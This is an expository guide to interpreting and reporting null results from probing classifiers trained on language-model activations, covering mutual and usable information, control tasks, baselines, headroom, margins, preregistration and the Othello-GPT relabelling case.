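# Reporting null and negative probing results

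## What a failed probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on the internal activations of a frozen neural network to predict some property of the network's input. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the activations carry information about it in a form the probe could extract. Poor predictions are much harder to interpret.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each vector using that token and the ones before it. The numbers at any stage are called activations. A researcher places a probe at a particular layer and token position, a combination called a cell. A prompt has many cells. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) recorded 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each at a single token position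 in Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. At that rate, a 200-token prompt has 12,400 vectors.

Suppose the property is whether a sentence's main verb is in the past tense. The researcher labels a set of sentences past or present, runs each one through the network and saves the activation *h* at the chosen cell. The researcher then splits them into a training set and a test set. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, and training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the sum high for past and low for present. Finally, the researcher checks whether the rule holds on the test set, which was not used in training.

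Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of test labels the probe gets right. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.75 means that the past-tense sentence scores higher in three out of four random pairs. Chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is always 0.5 for AUC, but for accuracy it depends on the mix of labels. If 80% of the sentences are in the past tense, a probe that always answers "past" gets 80% accuracy without having learned anything about tense.

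*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to studies from 2015 that classified fixed word vectors by grammar and meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) dates the method's heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued many properties present in activations. Findings that a property is absent are harder to trust than findings that one is present.

### From a null result to a negative claim

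A null result is the observation that one probe, on one cell and one dataset, did not score detectably above its baseline. A negative claim is the broader conclusion that the property is absent from the network, or not readable from it in some stated sense.

In the early years, researchers were quick to infer from a probe's failure that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018): "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state." Adi and colleagues (2017) inferred the same from a classifier that could not learn the property, though they added in parentheses that the property might only be "not encoded in a useful way." This inference overlooks what Sion calls the detection–absence asymmetry. A failed detection supports a conclusion about the instrument and the population tested, but that conclusion does not automatically extend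 to the whole model.

How much a failed probe shows depends on what "the model does not represent X" means. The claim could mean at least three things: the activations carry no information about X, no probe in some stated family can read X, or the model does not use X.

### No information about X

Information theory makes the strictest meaning precise, and also shows why a probe seldom tests it. Write *S* for the text, *R* for the activation, *T* for the property and *g(R)* for the probe's output. The mutual information *I(T;R)* measures, in bits, how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that computing one thing from another can lose information but never add any. The network computes *R* from *S*, and the probe computes its output from *R*, so

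*I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R) ≥ I(T;g(R))*.

A probing experiment gives a lower bound on how much information a model's activations carry about a property. A high estimate shows that the activations carry at least that much, but a low one leaves open whether they carry much more. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the bound as the entropy of the property minus the probe's cross-entropy, which is its average prediction error in bits. A useless probe therefore shows only that the activations carry at least zero bits, which is always true.

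The strict meaning has a further problem, because the middle term often equals the left-hand one. If every text produces a different activation, then in principle one can recover the text from the activation, so no information is lost. Pimentel and colleagues treated this one-to-one mapping as a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token, and this remains true after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts per search and found no collisions, and they recovered 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, using the activations at all positions of one layer. They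 conclude that missing information is not the reason when a probe fails.

If the prompt determines a property X, the claim that "the last-token activation carries no information about X" is false whatever a probe finds. But an activation at an earlier position may carry no information about X if the word that determines X comes later, because the network has processed only the text up to that point. The last-token activation may also carry no information about facts the prompt doesn't bear on, such as the result of an unmentioned coin toss.

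Pimentel and colleagues also measured an apparent lack of information that cannot be real. They compared activations from BERT, an older language model, with fastText vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. In principle, one can work out a word from its BERT activation and then look up its fastText vector, so by the inequality BERT must hold at least as much information about parts of speech. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no higher than the estimate for fastText. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, while the probe on fastText left 0.23. Taken at face value, this would mean that context removes information about Turkish grammar. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of fitting the probes on a finite training set.

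*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) derives the same asymmetry by comparing pairs of situations. If a probe gives different outputs for two situations, their activations must differ, but if it gives the same output, the activations may still differ unless the probe preserves all the information it reads.

### No probe of a stated family can read X

Most negative claims make more sense as claims about readability. A probe family is the set of functions available to a probe, such as all linear classifiers. *Conditional probing* (2021) formally defines a probe family as a set of functions, one for each setting of the parameters, that map a vector to a probability distribution over the labels.

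An activation can fully determine a property even when every linear probe for that property performs at chance. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and X is true when the coordinates match. The activation determines X, so it carries one full bit of information about X. But any weighted sum of the coordinates ranks a matching case above a non-matching one exactly half the time, counting ties as half, so every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. A network with one small hidden layer can classify every case correctly.

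Readability is also the more interesting question, because later layers and the people who build on a model's activations need the information in a form they can use. Pimentel and colleagues argue that information content is settled in advance, so they recommend studying "ease of extraction" instead. They concede that this is hard to define, and that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate definition.

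A claim that no probe in a family can recover a property covers every probe in that family, but an experiment trains only a few. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the choice of optimiser and starting values can hide what a representation contains, so a linear probe that failed to converge is poor evidence about linear probes in general.

### The model does not use X

A property can be present and readable in a model without affecting what the model does. Harding (2023) therefore treats carrying information about a property and using that information for a task as separate conditions for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria.

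Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can detect information that a model's task does not require. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained probes to predict tense from the resulting sentence vectors. For one architecture, the probe reached 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% when the same architecture had trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. In a separate comparison on the ordinary data, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy for that architecture from 82.48% to 61.40%.

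A failed probe does not show that the model makes no use of X, since the model may use X in a form that the probe family cannot detect. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the information inside the network and checks whether its behaviour changes. Belinkov describes two interventions that start from probes. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted a language model's activations along a probe's gradients and improved its subject–verb agreement on examples built to test it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained linear probes and projected out the directions they found, and showed that a property with high probe accuracy could be removed without much harm to the model's predictions. Both methods need a working probe to identify which directions to change, so after a null result the researcher must intervene some other way, for instance by swapping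 in activations from an input that differs only in X.

### Control tasks and the size of the probe

A larger probe family can only reveal more, which is a reason to use the largest. Pimentel and colleagues recommend choosing whichever probe performs best, however complex. The objection is that a large probe can learn the task from its training labels, with little help from the representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible answers but randomises the labels. In part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. No grammar explains the assignment, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task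 minus the accuracy on the control task. These are their figures for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The larger probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the smaller one on the real task, but it is nearly as accurate when the labels are meaningless, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo.

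Control tasks mainly guard against false findings of presence, but Hewitt and Liang also show that they can correct a false finding of absence. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network fed with the same word vectors. A probe with a hidden layer scored slightly lower on ELMo (97.0%) than on the untrained network (97.1%). Accuracy alone could suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech, but the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang interpret this to mean that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so the probe's accuracy there must come from something ELMo learned.

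Pimentel and colleagues object that a simple lookup table is the best solution to a control task, and that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at something legitimate. Belinkov reports later work finding the two sides' criteria almost equivalent. The objection still matters for negative claims, because each restriction that keeps a probe selective also makes it more likely to miss information that is present. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on, a bilinear probe (roughly, the linear option for pairs of words) got 89.0% right and a probe with two hidden layers got 93.9%, although the larger probe was much less selective. A researcher who wants to report that information is absent should therefore check that the larger probe fails too.

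Belinkov notes that control tasks that assign random labels to words are hard to apply to properties of whole sentences, but researchers have adapted the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the paper's control tasks therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat these controls by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

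### Why the old rule and its critics can both be right

Hupkes and Adi were right about readability if the probe resembles whatever will read the activations in practice. Adi states this condition in a parenthesis, judging usefulness by how people are likely to use the representation. If someone plans to feed sentence vectors to a simple classifier, and it cannot find tense in them, then tense is missing for that person's purposes. Hupkes and colleagues favoured linear probes because a more complex probe might infer features the network never uses. A low score from a linear probe is therefore evidence only against a linear code.

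Belinkov's caution is that "absolute claims about representation quality seem difficult to make." The score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and the data that trained it, so no score belongs to the representation alone. Belinkov thinks relative claims are in better shape, for example that one layer makes tense easier to extract than another. (Even there, as ELMo shows, the ranking can flip with the measure.)

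Ravichander and colleagues, again including Belinkov, write that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This is compatible with the earlier statement, despite the apparent conflict, because it is about whether a model uses information. A successful probe shows that information is available, but the tense experiment shows how little that implies about use. If the information is really absent, later stages cannot use it because it never reaches them. This argument holds only if the null result reflects real absence rather than a weak probe, and if the cell is the only route by which the information could travel. The second condition held in the sentence encoders of 2020, where everything the classifier received about a sentence went through one vector. In a transformer, later layers can get the same information from other token positions, so its absence from one cell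 shows much less.

### Eight explanations of one failed probe

Suppose a researcher writes short stories in which Anna and Ben pass a key back and forth, to test whether a model represents who holds it at the end. The researcher trains a linear probe at layer 12, on the last token, with 300 stories, and tests it on 60 more. The probe gets 32 right, or 53%, where chance is 50%. At least eight things could explain this result.

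1. The property is absent. The model does not keep track of the key. Its activations still determine the whole story, but nothing in the network has worked out the answer.
2. The probe family is wrong. The model might store who had the key first and, separately, whether the number of handovers was odd or even. Together these fix the answer, but as in the toy case above, no weighted sum can combine them.
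3. The layer or position is wrong. The model may work out the holder at layer 20, or keep the answer at the word "key" and not at the final full stop. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists assumptions that make such searches fail when they are false, among them that a concept sits in a single layer and looks the same throughout a text and across contexts.
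4. The researcher has coded the labels in the wrong terms. The labels say "Anna" or "Ben", while the model may track "the person mentioned first" and "the person mentioned second". If Anna comes first in half the stories, the two codings are unrelated. (Something like this happened with a network trained on the board game Othello.)
5. There is too little training data. With activations as wide as Gemma's, a linear probe has 5,376 weights to fit to 300 examples. It can match almost any labelling of the training stories perfectly and still carry nothing over to new ones.
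6. The test set is too small. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% would get 32 or fewer out of 60 about 18% of the time.
7. The labels are noisy. If the script that labels the stories mishandles "gave it back" and a random fifth of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 80% and one that is right 60% of the time appears to score 56%. This is an ordinary hazard: the rules Ravichander and colleagues used to label tense reproduced the standard benchmark's labels only 89.37% of the time.
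8. The software has a fault. If the code saves the activations in one order and the labels in another, every probe will score at chance, for every property. Sion guarded against one class of such errors by recomputing the model's output scores from the saved activations and checking that they matched.

Only the first of these eight explanations concerns a failure by the model, and any of them could produce the same 53% score. Several can also hold at once, so fixing one problem without improving the score does not rule out the others.

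In Sion's own experiment, Gemma had to choose between two routes through a small network of labelled points, described in text. Sion tested whether a probe on Gemma's activation just before the answer could identify a particular point on the route Gemma did not choose. Sion fixed the criterion for success before opening the test data. The probe had to pick the right point from six candidates in both puzzles of a related pair. Random guessing would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used simple features of the text plus Gemma's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

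Under the 2018 rule, that result would have passed for a clear absence. Sion then tested the same kind of probe on an easier target, a label printed in the prompt and tied to the route the model *did* choose, and it again scored near chance. Ordinary linear probes read the model's choice from its activations with 97–100% accuracy, so the activations themselves were sound. The problem was how the failed probe represented the candidates. It compared the activation with a fixed vector for each label, taken out of context. When Sion replaced those vectors with ones recorded as the model read the label in the prompt, accuracy on the easier question rose to about 96%. Accuracy on the original question also rose, to as much as 82% on single puzzles, but the probe could by then have been reaching the answer by elimination. Sion reports the original result as a failure of the measurement pipeline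 and does not claim that Gemma lacks a representation of the path it did not take.

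## Setting the claim, the baseline and the margin before probing

Sion set the pass mark in advance, so nobody could argue afterwards about whether 2.0% was a success. Any study that may end in a negative claim needs to settle four things before probing: what "absent" means, which model and inputs the claim covers, what baseline the score must beat, and how large a signal would matter. Changing any one of them can turn the same score from a finding into a null result.

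In the stories about Anna, Ben and the key, the claim "The model does not represent who holds the key" is too loose to test. A testable version might be that, in this model, on two-character stories with up to six handovers, no linear probe on the last token's activation at layer 12 predicts the final holder better than a rule that picks the last person named. This claim is about whether linear probes can read the holder from the activation, not whether the activation contains that information or the model uses it. It specifies the model, the inputs, the layer and token position, and the comparison, but it still lacks a margin.

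### Usable information

A claim about readability needs a measure of how much a given family of probes can read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one called V-information, where V stands for the family. It starts from the V-entropy, the lowest average prediction error that the family can reach:

*H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[R](T)]*

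Here *f[R](T)* is the probability that the probe *f* assigns to the true label *T* after reading the activation *R*, E is the average over examples, and inf is the lowest value the family can approach. *H_V(T)* is the same quantity for probes that receive no activation at all. V-information is the difference:

*I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)*

V-information is how much the activation improves the best prediction this family can make, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. It is never negative because the family must allow a probe to ignore its input. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero.

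If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For linear regression with fixed Gaussian noise, V-information is proportional to R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. In the earlier toy case of two matching coordinates, the mutual information is one bit and the V-information for linear probes is zero.

Computation can create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext in principle determines the plaintext, but a program built to process ordinary language gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. A network's layers can also make information easier to use. A probe may be unable to recover who ends up holding the key in a passage from layer 12 but recover it easily from layer 20, although the model has received no more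 text.

As with mutual information, a trained probe tends to underestimate the true value, while a negative claim needs an upper limit. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from a sample, but the bound is loose. For linear regression on 10,000 examples, with inputs, targets and weights of length at most 1, their formula allows an error of about 0.32 nats at 90% confidence (a nat is 1.44 bits), although the true value cannot exceed 0.5 nats. Researchers therefore have to rely on confidence intervals and positive controls.

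*Conditional probing* treats the choice of the probe family V as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property, and recommends choosing it for reasons outside the theory. For example, a researcher might choose linear probes because a planned monitoring tool will be linear. The report should give that reason, since a null result for linear probes matters mainly to readers who share it.

### What the activations add to a baseline

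Researchers often also probe a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, and subtract its score from the score on the activations. This can produce a false negative. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives an example in which a baseline tags 75% of a sentence's words correctly. It mislabels one use of "record", which appears as both a noun and a verb, because it gives both uses the word's more common tag. A second representation encodes only the tags that differ from the most common one for their word, and it scores 25%. The difference is −50 points, which looks like a clear null result even though the second representation encodes exactly the information the baseline lacks.

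Conditional probing gives the probe both at once. With *B* for the baseline, *R* for the activation and Perf for the probe's score, the measure is

*Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])*,

where the brackets join two vectors end to end and the zeros fill the activation's place. In Hewitt's example, the joint probe gets every word right and the result is +25 points. If the score is the negative of the prediction error in bits, this difference estimates the conditional V-information:

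*I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)*

The correction can change results. For part-of-speech tags in ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second, suggesting that the second layer had lost a fifth of the information. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the only information fading was already available in the word vectors. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning left the pattern across layers unchanged. A researcher who wants to claim that a layer adds nothing to the baseline should therefore report the conditional score.

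### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Conditional probing leaves open how much there was to add. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets each probe score between two reference points. One is the floor, the best R² that a declared set of simple inputs, *O*, can reach. The other is the ceiling, the best R² that the full input, *I*, can reach:

*floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)*

*ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T|I)] / Var(T)*

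*Var(T|O)* is the variance left in the target once *O* is known. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

*U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

A probe can score below the floor. "Floor" here means only that a score at or below this level is no evidence that the activations contain information beyond what the simple inputs provide.

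Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, the pooling of results from several studies. Each study reports an estimate, *x_i*, and the variance of its sampling error, *σ_i²*. The studies' true effects also differ, with a variance *τ²* that the transformer is not given. A good pooled estimate weights each study by 1/(σ_i² + τ²), so the model has to infer *τ²* from how widely the estimates scatter. The main probing target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the estimates. Garg could compute both exactly because Garg wrote the process that generated the data.

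Garg then moved the models to data in which sampling error accounted for most of the variation. These are the results for the largest model:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

No probe could have scored above 0.47 on the new data, and this one recovered about the same share of the available range as before. The raw scores alone would have suggested that the representation had broken down. Conditional probing alone would also have been misleading, because the gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The steady share does not show that the models coped well with the shift, since their prediction errors rose 12–15 times. Before the shift, their errors were within 3% of those of an ideal predictor that knows *τ²*, and afterward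 they were more than twice as large as the ideal predictor's. The shift made the task harder, but a model can also represent the right quantity and use it poorly.

### When a low score says nothing about the model

Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. Let *Z* be the hidden quantity the model has to infer, *X* the evidence about it, and *T* a function of *O* and *Z*.

The first is weak target sensitivity, where the target hardly depends on *Z*. If *L(O)* is the most that *T* can change per unit of *Z*, then

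*headroom ≤ E[L(O)² · Var(Z|O)] / Var(T)*.

The baseline score can be close to the maximum possible score. In the key stories, this would happen if the last person named almost always ended up with the key. Always picking the last person named would then score nearly 100%, and tracking the handovers could add almost nothing.

The second is weak identification, where the evidence reveals little about *Z*. If *M* is the most that *T* can vary as *Z* varies, then

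*headroom ≤ M² · MI(X;Z|O) / (2 · Var(T))*,

where MI is the mutual information, in nats, between the evidence and the hidden quantity once *O* is known. Now the ceiling falls to meet the floor, as it would if most stories ended with "one of them pocketed the key". In the meta-analysis case, most of the lost headroom came from the falling ceiling.

When the baseline is already close to the maximum score, a probe will score nearly the same on a model that tracks the property perfectly as on one that ignores it, so a null result cannot distinguish the two. Garg found an example in published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes scored 94–98%, but a classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversation scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the data cannot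 show whether the model represents its users.

A researcher planning a negative claim should therefore estimate the headroom first, and change the data if the headroom is small. Small headroom also makes *U* unstable. If the headroom is 0.02, an error of 0.02 in the probe's score changes *U* by 1.

The ceiling needs particular care in a negative study. For most published language-model probes, Garg could not estimate it and set it to 1, which can only lower *U*. This is cautious when claiming that a property is present, but it favours a claim that the property is absent. Suppose a probe scores 62% on the key stories with a floor of 50%. With the ceiling at 100%, it recovers 24% of the headroom. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the real ceiling is 80% and the probe recovers 40%.

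### Four baselines and the claims they support

The baseline determines what a null result denies.

| Baseline | What it contains | Negative claim after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Label frequencies | These probes cannot read the property here |
| Input text alone | Text features the researcher declares | The activations offer these probes nothing beyond those features |
| Token embeddings | The network's own word vectors, before any context | The layers add nothing readable to the words themselves |
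| Same architecture, random weights | The words, mixed by untrained layers | Training has made the property no easier to read |

Only the first row supports a claim that the property is absent from the activations. The other rows concern an increment over the baseline, which can be zero even when the property is perfectly readable from the activations. A richer baseline makes a null result more likely, but also makes it weaker evidence that the property is absent.

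Probes for geography show how the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. An earlier study trained probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of named places. Garg computed a baseline from the spelling of each name, using counts of two- to four-character sequences. For places around the world, this baseline reached an R² of 0.61, and the probes closed 63–77% of the gap between it and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the baseline reached 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37), while the probes scored 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger. A score of 0.36 suggests a map of the city when compared with chance, but it is a null result when compared with the spelling baseline, which can use the borough or street number that names often contain. Neither comparison shows that Llama-2 lacks such a map.

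A report should also give the baseline's dimensions and training-set size next to those of the activations, because the baseline's size can affect the comparison. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) looked for signs that a model had seen test questions during training by checking whether probes on its activations could separate suspect questions from fresh ones better than a declared set of text features could. In simulations with nothing to find, one version of the test raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 98.8% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit, so it scored lower and the activations looked better by comparison. A negative claim carries the opposite risk, that a small baseline matches the activations only because it has fewer weights to learn.

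### Comparing with a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard analyses, found "activity" related to human emotions. The paper proposes a similar check for neural networks. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network to get a score, *T_obs*, then repeats it on *B* copies with randomised weights. The p-value is

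*p = (1 + number of random copies scoring at least T_obs) / (B + 1)*.

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 copies of the network with random weights. The first was to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing. The later layers showed an upward trend, but no layer differed detectably from the random networks. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence reflects which words it contains, and a probe can use words like "awful" to predict the label. The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences, where only the middle layers beat the random networks.

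The third task repeated the world-places experiment on Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random copies kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. A fully random network would have been a different baseline, because its embeddings would have contained no learned information about place names. A report should therefore specify which weights were random.

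The paper warns against taking the part-of-speech result to mean that the other layers lack the information. Much of that information is already linearly readable from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing BERT with a random network therefore measures what training added at each layer. A researcher who fails to beat the random network can say that no added readability was detected. Saying that the property is unreadable would require a null result against chance, and BERT's layers did well against chance.

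### The objection that no baseline settles the matter

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that none of the usual baselines can establish the presence or absence of linguistic structure. They start from an experiment that used a probe to predict a word's neighbours from that word's activation in BERT. The probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2, compared with at most 12% before any context was added. A grammar probe might therefore predict grammar from these neighbours, even if BERT has no grammatical analysis of its own.

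A baseline isolates grammar only if it matches the representation in everything except grammar. Random word vectors and control tasks test only memorisation, and static embeddings leave out the neighbouring words. An untrained network includes context, but it may compress it differently from a trained network or keep different parts of it. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that nobody can build the right baseline without already understanding the representation.

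They also found that the comparison can reverse depending on the amount of training data. When probes had to label the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's static embeddings did better than its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, and worse with more. Researchers who stopped at 1,000 examples could have reported that context adds nothing. Joining each of ELMo's word vectors to a copy of itself adds no information, but with small training sets it made them outperform the first layer.

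The objection holds against absolute claims. If "linguistic structure" means something beyond every feature from which a probe could work out the answer, probe scores cannot show whether a representation contains it. But a claim about usable information concerns how much a stated probe family can predict from the representation beyond what it can predict from a stated input. That quantity is well defined whatever the representation contains, so the claim does not need a baseline that isolates grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves end by recommending claims about how easily a probe learns the task from a given representation.

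Their rival explanation can also become a baseline. A researcher can give the baseline probe the identities of the three words on either side and measure how much the activations add. When no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends a nested series in which each baseline contains the one before. For the key stories, the series might be label frequencies, then the last person named, then all the names in order. Readers can then see at which baseline the activations stop adding anything. The relative claim remains provisional, since a better probe may find more information in the activations.

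### Choosing and defending a margin

No experiment can show that a signal is exactly zero, so a negative claim needs a margin, which is the smallest readable signal that would matter for the question. Researchers have to justify the margin from the question, and they can do so in several ways.

The margin can be based on the probe's planned use or on the model's behaviour. If a team wants a probe to flag stories for human review, the margin can be the lowest accuracy at which reviewers would save time. If the model names the right holder 90% of the time when asked, a cell where the probe reaches 60% cannot by itself explain that performance. A researcher who wants to know where the answer comes from can then justify a wide margin, while one who wants to know whether the cell contains any information about the answer needs a narrow one.

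Suppose the rule of picking the last person named scores 56% on the key stories, and label errors cap accuracy at 96%, leaving 40 points of headroom. The researcher decides that a signal worth less than a quarter of that headroom could not support the planned monitor, and so sets the margin at 10 points. The negative claim is that no linear probe at this cell would score 66% or more. Reporting both the one-quarter share and the 66% threshold lets readers judge whether the margin was reasonable.

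The choice of units can make a useful signal look negligible. On a balanced yes-or-no question, a probe that is right 60% of the time, and equally reliable on both answers, gives only about 0.03 bits per example. But a majority vote over 25 independent readings of the same fact would be right about 85% of the time. Braun tests whether a whole set of questions leaked into training, so weak signals from many questions add up. In simulation, Braun's method had an 80% chance of detecting a separation of one to two accuracy points. A margin of 10 points would be far too wide for this leakage test.

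Sample size is a bad reason for choosing a margin. With 60 test stories, a five-point effect is easy to miss, but that does not make five points unimportant. Braun advises computing the power before collecting data and, if it cannot reach 0.8 for the effect of interest, saying so instead of running the study. The test against the margin happens during analysis, but the margin has to be set before there are any scores.

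### Registering the plan

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before running the probes. Its main use here is to keep researchers from choosing the question to fit the results. In the film-review experiment, a researcher who compares with guessing can accurately report that every layer of BERT represents sentiment, and one who compares with random networks can accurately report that no layer does so detectably. A reader who sees only one of these reports cannot tell whether the researcher chose the baseline for its relevance or for the result it gave. The same doubt arises when a researcher sets the margin after seeing the scores and it lies just above them.

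Garg recommends stating the target, the simple inputs and the full input before looking at any probe score. A plan for a negative study should also state the probe family, the cells, the margin and the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare what they are explaining and the scope of their claim, but exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. A researcher can explore on one set of stories and register the plan for a new set.

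The plan should also specify what result would count against the researcher's expectation. Braun lists hypotheses with numerical thresholds for the next stage of the work. One is that text features alone will separate questions split by date with at least 65% accuracy, and it counts as false if accuracy is below 55%. Another is that the signal will rise with the number of times a model was exposed to a question, and it fails if the curve is flat or changes direction.

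The registered outcomes should include "no verdict" and the conditions that trigger it. Braun's method returns no verdict when text features alone can distinguish the two sets of questions, because the probe may then be detecting a difference in topic or style. On one widely used dataset, those features reached 86% accuracy, so the method returned no verdict for either model tested. For the key stories, the plan might specify "no verdict" if the estimated headroom is less than twice the margin.

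Researchers can correct mistakes in a plan after registering it. Braun originally treated the correction for surface differences between the two sets as a known quantity, and one test on a deliberately contaminated model gave a p-value of 0.0075. But the correction was an estimate that depended on a random split of the data, and across eight splits it varied more than the chance distribution used for the test. Once Braun included that variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745 and the result was inconclusive. Because the original procedure is on record, readers can see what changed and that the change weakened the evidence for the finding.

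## Reporting the probes, layers and positions that were tried

A report of a null result has to list the probes the researcher actually ran, even if a registered plan lists the intended ones, because the result covers only the probes that were run. "Linear probes failed" leaves out how the researcher coded the labels, which fitting method and settings they used, and which layers and tokens they read. A probe can recover a property easily under one combination of these choices and score near chance under another. If a report omits any of them, readers may mistake the failure of one combination for a fact about the model.

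### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of moves. The model, Othello-GPT, was never given the board itself, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether it represented the board internally, the researchers trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty.

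Linear probes did poorly, with error rates above 20% at all eight layers, compared with 27–29% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with 25–26% on the random network. Li and colleagues inferred that if the model represented the board, the representation did "not have a simple linear form."

They had searched every layer with two probe families, compared the results with a random network and published all the scores. But they had tried only one way of coding the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and labelled each square relative to the player about to move: mine, yours or empty. These are their accuracies, in per cent:

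| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | One hidden layer, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

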